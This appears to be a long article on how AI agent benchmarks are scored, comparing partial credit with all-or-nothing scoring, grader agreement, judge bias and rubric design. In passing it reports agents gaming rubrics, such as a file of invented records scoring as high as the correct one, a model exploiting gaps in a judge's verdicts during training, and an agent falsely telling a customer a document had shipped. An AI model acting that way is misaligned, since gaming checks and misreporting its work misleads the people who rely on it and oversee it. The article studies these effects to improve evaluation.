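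AI agents rarely guess between fixed options on open-ended tasks, but easy criteria can inflate their scores as guessing does. If four of a task's ten criteria require only that the file opens, has a title, uses the right format and mentions the client, almost any output earns at least 40% in mean credit. These criteria have no effect on the strict score unless an agent misses one.

### A licence exam for nurses

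The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, switched to partial credit in 2023. Before that, an answer was scored as entirely right or entirely wrong, according to Lecturio's *Partial Credit Scoring* (2024), a guide from a test-preparation company. Slides published by AACN, an association of nursing schools, describe three methods of giving partial credit. In one, candidates gain a point for each correct selection and lose a point for each incorrect one, and a negative total counts as zero. Without the deduction, a candidate could get full marks by selecting everything. With it, if three of five options are correct, selecting all five earns 3 − 2 = 1 point out of 3.

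The exam is adaptive, meaning a computer chooses each question based on its current estimate of the candidate's ability. NCSBN (2023), which runs the exam, told educators that each question used to have a single difficulty, but a partial-credit question now has a separate difficulty for each score point. NCSBN says this makes the ability estimates more precise. That agrees with the theory, but it is not independent evidence because NCSBN is describing its own exam.

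The final result is still pass or fail. The exam uses partial credit to estimate ability and compares the estimate with a fixed standard, so candidates don't need full marks on any particular question. An AI benchmark could work the same way, but a pass would mean a model is good enough overall, not that it completes a given share of tasks without error.

### Linked criteria

The formula for reliability treats agreement between items as a sign that they measure a real difference, but criteria can also agree because they overlap. Suppose someone adds to the rubric a reworded copy of each of the ten criteria, whose average correlation was 0.098, and each copy always gets the same verdict as its original. The average correlation rises to 0.145 and the estimated reliability rises from 0.52 to 0.77, although the copies add no information about any response.

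Real rubrics have milder versions of this problem, because failures with a shared cause are evidence of only one mistake. An analyst who treats them as separate results will overestimate the score's precision.

Verhelst and Verstralen offer a way round this. They prove that the partial credit model can describe the total score on a group of yes-or-no parts even when the parts depend on each other in complicated ways. The analyst doesn't have to specify how the parts are linked, but must treat the whole group as one item and make sure that different groups are independent among test-takers of equal ability. For an AI benchmark, the natural group is the task, so a hundred tasks with ten criteria each count as a hundred results, not a thousand.

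### A reliable score can measure the wrong thing

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users want it to measure. A test that scored essays by their length would be almost perfectly reliable, because every grader would get the same count, but it would measure writing ability poorly.

The same problem can arise with partial credit. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, the correlation between a test score and some outcome of interest is

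correlation with the outcome = correlation between true ability and the outcome × √reliability

With the reliabilities from the medical exams, the highest possible correlation with an outcome is 0.84 for the strict score and 0.87 for partial credit. This advantage is so small that a slight loss of validity cancels it. Suppose the outcome is whether a client can use an agent's work without changes, and the strict score measures exactly the right ability. If the ability behind partial credit correlates with the right one at less than 0.97, the strict score is the better predictor despite its lower reliability. In practice, neither score will measure exactly the right ability, and only data on the outcome can show which comes closer.

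Reliability doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the AI judge gave credit for 10.4% of the elements that were missing from a response. Yet reliability was almost the same with the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as with the correct ones (0.5231).

### What a third grade adds

Pass-or-fail verdicts on single criteria discard information too. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as a comparison of a hidden score with a cut-off. Suppose a judge passes an output on a criterion if its hidden score is above 70, and 16% of outputs pass. If the scores follow a bell curve, their average must be about one standard deviation below 70. The verdicts would be the same whether the average was 60 with a standard deviation of 10 or 50 with a standard deviation of 20.

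A middle grade, for criteria that an output partly meets, settles the question. If that grade starts at 50, the two cases look quite different:

| Hidden scores | Not met | Partly met | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 60, standard deviation 10 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Average 50, standard deviation 20 | 50% | 34% | 16% |

Two cut-offs, which create three grades, are enough to determine the average and spread of a bell curve. Cole proves this for several criteria at once, including the correlations between them. Under these assumptions, a fourth or fifth grade would not resolve any more ambiguity of this kind. If the scores don't follow a bell curve, extra grades can reveal more, but changes within a single grade can never be detected.

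Cole is concerned with training, where developers often use a judge's verdicts as rewards and a model may learn to exploit whatever the verdicts don't capture. In the experiments, a judge graded a small language model's answers to mathematics and science questions on seven criteria. Cole then stretched the estimated distribution of hidden scores by a factor of 1.5 around the cut-off, one criterion at a time. All 14 stretches changed the results with three grades but left the pass-or-fail results unchanged. A statistical test on 1,024 outputs would detect each change at least 96.5% of the time, but only if the tester knew both distributions exactly, which nobody does in practice.

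The result also depends on the judge's cut-offs staying fixed, but they appeared to drift during training by more than sampling error could explain. Each additional grade adds a cut-off that can drift. On a set of health questions, Cole's model of how scores change during training did worse than assuming no change, so the conclusions may not extend to tasks whose criteria improve separately.

If a model learns a confident, polished style that raises its score on each criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects general quality, even a continuous score cannot distinguish this change from real improvement. Cole constructed two cases with identical grades on all seven criteria but a predicted difference of 18 percentage points in the share of correct answers. Four searches through real training outputs found no natural example, so the danger is so far theoretical. To detect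 such a change, a developer would need evidence outside the rubric, such as known correct answers or an independent judge.

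## Whether graders agree on outputs with many parts

An independent judge can expose errors in a rubric score only if its own verdicts are sound. Benchmark builders rarely have known correct verdicts to check against, so they ask two or more graders to judge the same outputs and measure how often the graders agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can be high for a bad reason. If nearly every output meets a criterion, two graders who almost always answer "met" will agree almost every time, even if neither reads the outputs. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

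kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Suppose two graders each give a full pass to 50 of 100 outputs and disagree on six, so they agree on 94%. If each passed outputs at random at that rate, they would both pass an output 25% of the time and both fail it 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

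On a hard benchmark, where full passes are rare, the same 94% agreement gives a much lower kappa:

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only one passes | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each grader passes 50 outputs | 47 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 50% | 0.88 |
| Each grader passes 5 outputs | 2 | 92 | 6 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |

The second kappa reflects real disagreement rather than a quirk of the formula, even though the graders agreed on 94 outputs in both rows. The strict score counts passes, and the graders agreed on only two of the eight outputs that at least one of them passed.

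Percentage agreement and kappa can rank graders differently. Xu and colleagues had three AI judges grade the same responses to open-ended instructions, and the closest pair agreed on 94.5% of the verdicts. Kappa for that pair was 0.64, because the responses met about 90% of the criteria and chance alone would produce about 85% agreement. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge with human annotations on 664 criteria for maths solutions. Agreement was lower, at 89.3%, but kappa was higher, at 0.76, because the verdicts were more evenly split between met and unmet. Percentage agreement better shows how many verdicts would change with another grader, while kappa better shows how well the graders tell met criteria from unmet ones.

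Krippendorff's alpha is a more flexible relative of kappa:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with missing ratings. On a five-point scale, it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. For two graders who give yes-or-no verdicts and pass outputs at similar rates, it nearly equals kappa.

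Neither statistic measures whether the verdicts are right, because graders can make the same mistake. Both statistics also differ from reliability in the psychometric sense, which depends on how much the test-takers differ from one another.

### How grading errors add up

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 3% of the criteria an output meets, and its errors are independent. On a task with 20 criteria, a perfect answer would get 97% of the credit on average but would have only a 54% chance (0.97^20) of passing every criterion. A flawless model could therefore get an all-or-nothing score of 54%. The chance of a full pass rises to 74% with ten criteria per task and 86% with five.

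Graders also make the opposite mistake and pass criteria that an output misses. If a grader wrongly fails a share u of the met criteria and wrongly passes a share v of the missed ones, an output that misses m of its k criteria gets a full pass with probability

v^m × (1 − u)^(k − m)

Suppose v is 10%, close to the rate for the AI judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, and u is 3%. An output that misses one of 20 criteria then gets a full pass 5.6% of the time, and one that misses two gets it 0.6% of the time, so wrongful passes mostly benefit near misses.

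Near misses can be common. Suppose 5% of outputs are perfect, 40% miss exactly one criterion and the rest miss several. The perfect outputs contribute 2.7 percentage points to the measured strict score, and the near misses contribute 2.2. The total is close to the correct 5%, but nearly half of the outputs that pass are incomplete.

Mean credit is more forgiving. A model that meets a share p of the criteria gets an average score of

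v + (1 − u − v) × p

With the same error rates, models that meet 80% and 90% of the criteria score 79.6% and 88.3%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8.7, but their order stays the same as long as the grader has the same error rates on every model.

These calculations change if errors are correlated. If a grader wrongly fails each of 20 criteria 3% of the time, mean credit for perfect answers is 97% regardless of correlation, but a perfect answer's chance of a full pass can be anywhere from 40% to 97% (the Fréchet bounds). The chance is 97% if the errors all fall on the same few answers, for instance because the grader opened the wrong file and failed everything in it.

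Errors tied to particular criteria are harder to fix. If 3% of criteria, scattered at random, are so badly worded that the grader always marks them as failed, 46% of tasks with 20 criteria contain at least one, and no model can pass those tasks. A majority vote of three judges would cut independent errors from 3% to about 0.3% and raise a perfect answer's chance of a full pass to 95%, but it would not fix the errors caused by badly worded criteria.

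Running the same judge more than once on the same output helps separate chance errors from stable ones. Xie and colleagues had their judge grade ten solutions ten times each, and its verdicts matched 98.3% of the time. It matched the human annotations only 89.3% of the time, so most of its disagreement with people is probably a stable difference in judgement that repeated grading wouldn't remove. In Rupawalla's banking benchmark, by contrast, random variation may explain much of the disagreement on multi-turn tasks, where a simulated colleague can change the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 32 attempts at these tasks and repeated its own verdict on 97.1% of the criteria, hardly more than the 96.4% on which it agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol across all attempts. Two of the 32 attempts changed from a full pass to a failure or the reverse.

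### Images judged whole or in parts

Graders might agree more when a judgement is divided into narrower questions. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, using pictures from four image generators. With one rating template, people rated how consistent the whole image was with the prompt, from 1 to 5. With another, they labelled each word of the prompt as aligned with the image or not. With a third, they answered a separate question about each part of the prompt. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for two sets of prompts, one written to test specific skills such as counting and one drawn from existing collections.

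| Generator | Skill prompts: whole image | Skill prompts: words | Skill prompts: questions | Existing prompts: whole image | Existing prompts: words | Existing prompts: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Muse | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| SDXL | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| SD1.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

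On the skill prompts, both part-by-part templates beat the overall scale for every generator. On the existing prompts, the overall scale beat the questions for Muse and SDXL, and narrowly beat the word labels for SDXL. The overall scale's worst result, 0.36, was for the oldest generator. Wiles and colleagues tentatively attribute this result to poor image quality.

Besides dividing the task more or less finely, the templates offer different answer options, and raters spent about 30 seconds longer on an image when labelling words than when using the scale. Extra attention could account for some of the extra agreement. Narrow questions can also produce consistently wrong scores. For a prompt that specified a scene without cars, raters using the question template had to answer whether there were cars. Three images with full marks under both other templates scored 0.5 under this one.

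In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) changed the wording of the questions without splitting the judgement into parts. Crowd workers rated 200 image-caption pairs. One version of the questions used generic labels on a five-point scale, and the other was more specific, asking, for example, whether an image looked AI-generated or real. With the more specific version, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched the caption, and from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism. More precise wording can therefore raise agreement without dividing the task, and may partly explain why part-by-part templates do well.

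The choice of raters mattered even more. With the specific wording, alpha for the match to the caption was 0.10 among workers selected for experience and 0.44 among workers with the platform's "Master" status. The experienced workers also took half as long per image and rated the generated images much higher for realism, at 3.81 out of 5 compared with 2.65. In a later test of four generators, the Masters' alpha fell from 0.48 on ordinary captions to 0.19 on a harder set that included long texts, rare words and misspellings. An agreement figure therefore depends on the raters and the tasks as well as the rating method. Otani and colleagues also surveyed 37 papers on image generation. Of the 20 that used human ratings, none reported how far the raters agreed.

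In *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026), three annotators chose the better of two captions for a photograph. The captions differed in one object, attribute or relation. Some described a single part of the scene, such as "There is a dark brown sofa", and others described several parts. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.86 for single-part captions and 0.77 for captions with several parts, but accuracy was about 94% on both.

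Agreement can differ even when accuracy doesn't, because it also depends on whether annotators make the same mistakes. If annotators are right 94% of the time and make their mistakes independently, alpha should be about 0.78, assuming that the correct caption was equally often the first and the second option. Alpha for whole captions was close to that, so the mistakes there seem to have been independent. The higher alpha for single parts suggests that annotators tended to miss the same questions, perhaps because some were ambiguous. The lower alpha for whole captions is therefore poor evidence that people judge them less accurately. The task was also easier than rating an image against a long prompt, because the options differed in only one detail.

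Agreement between people and an automatic grader can depend on how researchers combine the human ratings. In *SANEval*, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) had four people rate 500 images from 1 to 5. The correlation between their software's scores and the average human rating was 0.222 when they rounded the averages to whole numbers, but 0.104 when they didn't. Unrounded averages contain more information, so 0.104 is probably the fairer figure.

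### Rubrics for written answers

Even specialists can disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for 282 real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families, extending the approach of HealthBench, in which health professionals wrote a rubric for each conversation. To check the grading, two oncology fellows independently judged 424 all-or-nothing criteria on 40 questions. The kappa for their agreement was 0.518.

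Despite that figure, the two fellows disagreed often. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.855 between them, which is twice the number of criteria both marked as met, divided by their combined number of "met" verdicts. If the fellows passed criteria at about the same rate, the two statistics imply that each marked about 70% of the criteria as met and that they disagreed on about one in five. A question had about 11 criteria, so if the disagreements were independent, the fellows would give identical verdicts on a whole rubric only about 9% of the time.

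Vague wording probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because an AI model had already revised the rubrics on which two AI graders' scores differed by more than 20 points. Zhao and colleagues use weighted credit, which lets many of the disagreements cancel out. A strict score on the same rubrics would depend heavily on which fellow did the grading.

The benchmark's AI judge, GPT-5, had an average kappa of 0.528 with the two fellows, about the same as they had with each other. It could therefore replace one fellow about as well as the other fellow could. But the fellows agreed only moderately, so this is a low standard.

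The kappa of 0.76 in the maths study is higher partly because the study's criteria leave less room for opinion. One criterion requires a solution to multiply two given equations and obtain 12 on the right-hand side. Two of the paper's authors also did the annotation, and they presumably knew better than outsiders what each criterion meant.

Graders can disagree about a single criterion and still agree on the strict score. In Rupawalla's single-turn banking tasks, the two AI judges agreed on 97.0% of the criteria they assessed and on 97.8% of the verdicts on whole tasks. Agreement on whole tasks was higher than one might expect from the product rule because most attempts failed, many of them on a mandatory requirement or on several criteria at once. A dispute over one criterion therefore often made no difference to the result.

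Both judges also received the same results from automatic checks, which raises their agreement on whole tasks. Adding 408 criteria that a program had already marked as failed for both judges raises kappa from 0.863 to 0.912 but adds no evidence about the judges. On the multi-turn tasks, both judges read shortened records for 97.5% of the attempts. If the missing text contained evidence that a criterion was met, both could have made the same mistake, which would count as agreement.

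### Changing the judge

If one judge is stricter than another on every model, scores fall but rankings stay the same. Xu and colleagues found almost exactly this. On the same responses from 14 models, their three judges gave these average strict scores:

| Judge | Average strict score of the 14 models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2% |

Changing the judge moved each model's score by 5.0 to 8.7 points, but the rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.97. A small difference in leniency is enough to produce such a gap. AI judges decided about 5.4 criteria per task, and a program decided the rest. If the extra failures were independent, GPT-5.5 would have to reject only about 2% of the criteria that Opus accepted to produce the seven-point gap between the two judges. That gap is much larger than the 1.8 points between Claude Sonnet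 4.5 and 4.6, so those two models could switch order if a strict judge scored one and a lenient judge scored the other.

A judge that favours particular models is a greater danger to rankings. GPT-OSS 120B gave its own responses 2.8 points more than the other two judges did on average. Its scores for two unrelated Qwen models exceeded the other judges' by even more, so Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that it favoured itself. Opus 4.6 gave itself and Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points more than the other judges did, compared with an average gap of about 5 points across all 14 models. This could reflect a preference for its own model family. It could also reflect a shared reading of the instructions, since Opus 4.6 had written the tasks and their rubrics. Opus 4.6 ranked Sonnet 4.6 above both Gemini models, while the other two judges ranked Sonnet 4.6 below them.

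Who writes the rubric can affect scores more than who judges the output. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the oncology fellows' rubrics with ones written by GPT-5, scores rose by 17.9 points on average, though the ranking of models stayed similar.

When models are close, even a slight change can alter which one leads. On Rupawalla's multi-turn tasks, the leader in average score, a gated form of partial credit, depended on the judge:

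| Model | Average score, judged by GPT-6.1 Sol | Average score, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 0.566 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 0.571 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 0.465 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 0.422 |

Opus lost the lead when it was the judge, the reverse of what self-preference would predict, but it had the most full passes under both judges. The differences between the models were too uncertain to show that the strict score is more robust in general. Rupawalla made 24 comparisons, covering every pair of models on both measures for single-turn and multi-turn tasks. Only three, all on single-turn tasks, showed a difference that chance could not easily explain.

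### When automatic tests reject correct work

Repeated runs of a program that checks an output always agree, whether or not the result is right. Xu and colleagues excluded one formatting constraint whose checker failed any response with an asterisk outside a bullet point, even if the asterisk marked bold text.

Tests of computer code have the same weakness on a larger scale. SWE-bench gives AI agents problems from real software projects and runs tests on their solutions. OpenAI introduced a screened version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that this version had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

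Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose the tests for 10% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution, and those tasks are as hard as the rest. A model that can solve half of the tasks scores 45%, and 5 of its 55 failures per hundred tasks are correct solutions that the tests rejected. A model that can solve 90% scores 81%, and 9 of its 19 failures are correct solutions. No model can score above 90%, so progress seems to stall while models are still improving. Partial credit for passing some of a task's tests would reduce the effect but wouldn't fix the faulty tests.

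Automatic tests also let through bad work, as METR found when maintainers reviewed code that had passed. Benchmark builders can check for both kinds of error by grading outputs whose correct verdict they already know. Rupawalla did this with altered versions of the banking tasks. In one, the agent had permission to give a customer part of some sale proceeds but had to ask how much. The grader accepted an agent that waited for the answer and rejected one that guessed, even if it guessed the right amount. In another, the agent falsely told the customer that a vehicle's title document had been signed and shipped. That attempt passed every automatic check, but the AI judge caught the false statement.

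## Which score suits which purpose

The attempt that falsely told a bank customer a document had shipped passed every automatic check but failed one other criterion. It gets zero under strict scoring, while under mean credit it loses only that criterion's share of the score. Choosing between the two means judging how much partly finished work is worth and to whom.

### The case for all-or-nothing scoring

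Some work has little value until it is complete, and some does harm if it is incomplete. *sudo L7* gives examples of code that works but nobody should ship. One is a password manager that has every requested feature but displays saved passwords in plain text. Another is a stock-alert dashboard that looks finished but shows only simulated prices, with no notice to the user. Both could score highly under mean credit. The benchmark's pass rule is strict partly because one overstated claim in a colleague's report makes a reviewer doubt the rest of it.

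Partial credit can also reward an agent for almost nothing. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a data-extraction benchmark whose rubric graded the form of a submission and the agent's own account of its work. An empty data file with tidy documentation scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file.

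A pass also has a plain meaning, which an average of partial scores lacks. On *sudo L7*, Claude Fable 5.2 passes 52.2% of attempts, so just over half its attempts meet every requirement the task's author considered essential. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, most runs with a higher final score than the human reference solution still failed because they missed a threshold on at least one measure.

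A supporter of partial credit can reply that these arguments assume a good rubric. Requiring an attempt to meet every criterion makes sense only if every criterion is essential, and 913 of the 1,287 criteria in *sudo L7* are not grounds for failing an attempt. Strict scoring can also reward doing nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test. In those tasks the right outcome was an unchanged database, for example because the customer's ticket was non-refundable.

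### The case for partial credit

Partial credit shows differences between models that all-or-nothing scoring barely picks up. Gandhi and colleagues tested two versions of the OpenCUA model on PowerPoint tasks. The larger one fully completed 28% of tasks and the smaller one 24%, but their average partial-credit scores were further apart, at 0.42 and 0.36.

Partial credit also separates a near miss from an empty answer. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, reports that Claude Opus met 81% of criteria on average, and concludes that leading agents meet most criteria even on tasks they fail. But that average includes the tasks Opus passed. If Opus passed more than 62% of all tasks, it met fewer than half of the criteria, on average, on the rest. The same caution applies to the claim by Vidgen and colleagues that failed attempts can still be partly useful. Gemini 3 Flash's mean credit of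 39.5% and pass rate of 24.0% imply that its failed attempts met about a fifth of their criteria on average, or fewer than one of the usual four.

The highest-stakes argument for partial credit is that it can give early warning of dangerous capabilities. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack scores zero under all-or-nothing scoring, but it would be very useful to a criminal who can do the tenth. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on replicating 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and proposed the results as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best agent earned 21.0%. On three of the papers, human experts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work. All-or-nothing scoring would probably have given all of them zero, and the scores would have stayed at zero through a great deal of progress.

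A supporter of strict scoring can answer that credit for the early stages may be a poor guide to success at the last one. Starace and colleagues also ran a cheaper version of their test that grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. Scores for o1, an OpenAI model, on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. A warning system therefore needs to track the hardest steps separately, because gains on the easy steps alone can raise an average for years.

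Graders are also least accurate in the middle of the scale. Gandhi and colleagues had people prepare slide decks at four levels of completion and checked whether the rubric placed each deck at the intended level. It did so for 100% of the decks with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress.

### Two tasks with eight of ten criteria met

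Suppose an office asks an agent to find the current prices of ten suppliers, and the agent gets eight right. Each price is useful alone, so mean credit of 80% seems fair and a strict score of zero seems absurd. But the value of the work also depends on whether the user can see the errors, and mean credit is 80% either way. Suppose a person needs six minutes to find a price and two to check one. If the agent leaves the two missing prices blank and the user trusts the rest, finishing the list takes 12 minutes instead of 60, a saving of 80%. If the agent fills in two wrong prices without marking them, the user has to check all ten and redo two, which takes 32 minutes and reduces the saving to 47%.

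Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database and meets eight of ten requirements, but it loses some records and leaves customers unable to log in. The company has to restore the old database, so the eight successes are worth nothing to it, and all-or-nothing scoring is right to give the agent zero. If the agent also deleted the original records, the company is worse off than before, and even zero is too high.

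The agent's developer might see the second task differently. If last year's model met two of the ten requirements, meeting eight is a sign of progress, although neither result is usable. The developer needs the graded score to decide whether a training method works, while a company needs the strict score before it decides whether to hand over its database.

### Value curves

Plotting an output's value V against the share s of its criteria that it meets makes the disagreement clearer. A linear curve is V = s. A threshold curve stays at zero until s reaches some point, then jumps to full value. A convex curve, such as V = s³, stays low for most of the range and climbs steeply at the end.

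| Criteria met | Linear | Threshold at 75% | Threshold at 100% | Convex, s³ | Convex, s¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 86% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Work that earns 80% credit therefore has most of the full value if its parts are useful separately, or if the task has slack and 75% is good enough. It has about half the value on the milder convex curve, which might suit a report that needs some rework, and none if one gap spoils the whole.

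Mean credit equals the average value of a model's work if value rises linearly with credit, and the strict score equals it if only perfect work has value. If value follows any convex curve from 0 to 1, the average lies between the two scores. Gemini 3 Flash's work in *APEX-Agents* would then be worth between 24.0% and 39.5% of the value of perfect work. Publishing both scores lets readers estimate the value within this range using their own convex curve. The value can exceed mean credit if the threshold for full value is below 100%, and it can fall below the strict score if failures do damage. If cleaning up after a failed attempt costs half as much as a successful one is worth, a pass rate of 52.2% yields a net value of only 28%.

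The choice of curve can also change which model ranks higher. In the invented example from the start, Model A always meets four of five criteria, while Model B meets all five on half the tasks and two on the rest. With V = s², A's work is worth 64% and B's 58%. With V = s³, A's is worth 51% and B's 53%. The order changes at a power of about 2.75, a number with no basis in first principles.

It is better to measure the curve than to assume its shape. One approach, described by METR, is to estimate what it would cost a person to reach the agent's score and subtract the cost of the agent. If people meet 80% of the criteria in two hours but need ten hours to meet them all, an agent that scores 80% replaces two of the ten hours of work, and the curve is convex. The saving is real only if the person can continue from the agent's output, as in the earlier estimates of repair time for agent-written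 code.

METR also points out that a gain in reliability, the chance that an agent succeeds at all, can be worth more when reliability is already high. Going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, presumably because nobody has to check the work at 100%. One way to account for this is to count the "nines" in the reliability, so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

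### Trees and gates

Most recent benchmarks use a rule somewhere between mean credit and the strict score. Starace and colleagues arrange their 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in trees, one for each paper. A paper's main contributions branch into smaller and smaller requirements, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. A criterion's share of the final score is therefore the product of its shares at each level. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 3 and 1, and the first splits equally into writing the code, running it and matching the published result. Each of those three is worth 3/4 × 1/3, or 25% of the total. An agent that writes and runs the code but gets the wrong result, and never starts on the second contribution, scores 50% without having replicated anything. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching the results would be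 enough to define replication, but they added the other two kinds of criteria so that scores would improve incrementally.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, also uses trees, but marks some criteria as critical. At each branch,

- the score is 0 if any critical criterion falls short of full marks;
- otherwise it is the average of the non-critical criteria, or 1 if there are none.

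One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical and the five pieces earn partial credit, so an answer with four suitable pieces scores 80% if it keeps to the budget and 0 if it doesn't. Some branches are sequential. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper earns nothing for the address.

This is the hard gate that Gandhi and colleagues softened for slides. In their example, an agent had to add an item called vCPU4 to a slide. It drew the required circle, but put it in the wrong place and left a related diagram unchanged. The *Mind2Web 2* rule gives 0. The revised rule, for a branch with both kinds of criteria, gives some credit:

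branch score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

Here C is the average score on the critical criteria and N is the average on the others. If a branch has only one kind of criterion, its score is simply the average across its criteria. The next table applies both rules to a branch with three critical criteria.

| Critical criteria met | Other criteria met | *Mind2Web 2* rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
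| None | All | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | All | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 of 3 | None | 0 | 0.03 |
| All | None | 0 | 0.70 |
| All | Half | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| All | All | 1 | 1 |

The top row describes an untouched slide deck, which meets criteria such as "no unwanted changes" only because nothing was done to it. Both rules rightly give it zero, whereas mean credit would give it some points. The fourth row shows an odd result of the older rule, under which an answer that meets every essential requirement and no others scores the same as an empty one.

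The revised rule is better for tracking progress, but whether it is fairer depends on what the user does with the slide. Someone who will edit it anyway saves a little time by having the circle, but someone who presents it unchecked shows the audience a misleading picture and would be better off with the original slide.

*DeliverBench* (2026), which tests multi-stage projects, separates the two jobs more cleanly. Ordinary criteria have weights from 1 to 10, positive for requirements and negative for faults. Fatal criteria have a weight of zero and graders check them separately, so an agent earns no points for avoiding a fatal fault. In *sudo L7*, the grader returns a verdict on each criterion without seeing how important it is, so anyone with the stored verdicts can apply a different scoring rule later without grading the work again.

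### Subtracting what an empty answer earns

An answer with no content should score zero, and under many rubrics it doesn't. The usual correction is to rescale the score between that of an empty answer, b, and that of a perfect one, a:

corrected score = (s − b) / (a − b)

To combine tasks with different scales, *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) converts each score so that a baseline, such as an empty answer, gets 0 and a perfect answer gets 1. If an empty answer earns 40% and a perfect one 100%, a score of 70% becomes 50%. In one task, agents had to build a tool for detecting AI-written text, and guessing scores 0.5. GPT 5.6 Sol's score of 0.500 therefore becomes 0, and GLM 5.3 Flash's 0.742 becomes 0.48.

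Empty answers earn credit mainly through criteria about avoiding faults, and how much they earn depends on how those criteria are worded. Suppose a rubric has two requirements and a rule against harmful advice, each worth one point. If the rule is worded as "contains no harmful advice", an empty answer scores 1 out of 3. If it is worded as "contains harmful advice", with a penalty of one point, an empty answer scores 0 out of 2. *PRBench* (2025), a set of legal and financial questions, reduces the effect of wording by adjusting for the lowest score each rubric allows. This sets zero at the worst possible answer, so an empty answer can still score above zero.

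*MetaRubric* (2026) instead makes the correction criterion by criterion. With bₖ equal to 1 if an answer meets criterion k by default and 0 if it doesn't, the score before limits and other adjustments is

(sum of wₖ × (sₖ − bₖ)) / (sum of wₖ × (1 − bₖ))

In the example, an empty answer scores 0%, a harmless answer that meets one of the two requirements scores 50%, and a harmful answer that meets neither scores −50%.

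Subtraction can't fix a rubric that checks the wrong thing. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues examined, the file of invented records would still get full marks after the correction. To fix the benchmark, they had to compare the submitted records with the true ones and make the models do work that the agent software had been doing for them. Eight models that had been indistinguishable then had scores ranging from 0 to 0.974.

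It doesn't suit τ-bench either. An agent that checks the ticket and refuses the refund has earned its pass, and subtracting 38% would penalise it for the tasks' design. Better tasks avoid the problem, and developers can check for it by scoring an agent that does no work. A do-nothing agent passes none of the 397 tasks in *MultiVerse* (2026). *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of biological image analysis, tested an empty folder and a report describing work that nobody had done. Both got an outcome score of zero on every task, and a perfect submission got 1.

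### When the criteria don't settle the comparison

Even a complete list of criteria, judged without error, may not determine which of two outputs is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
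|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
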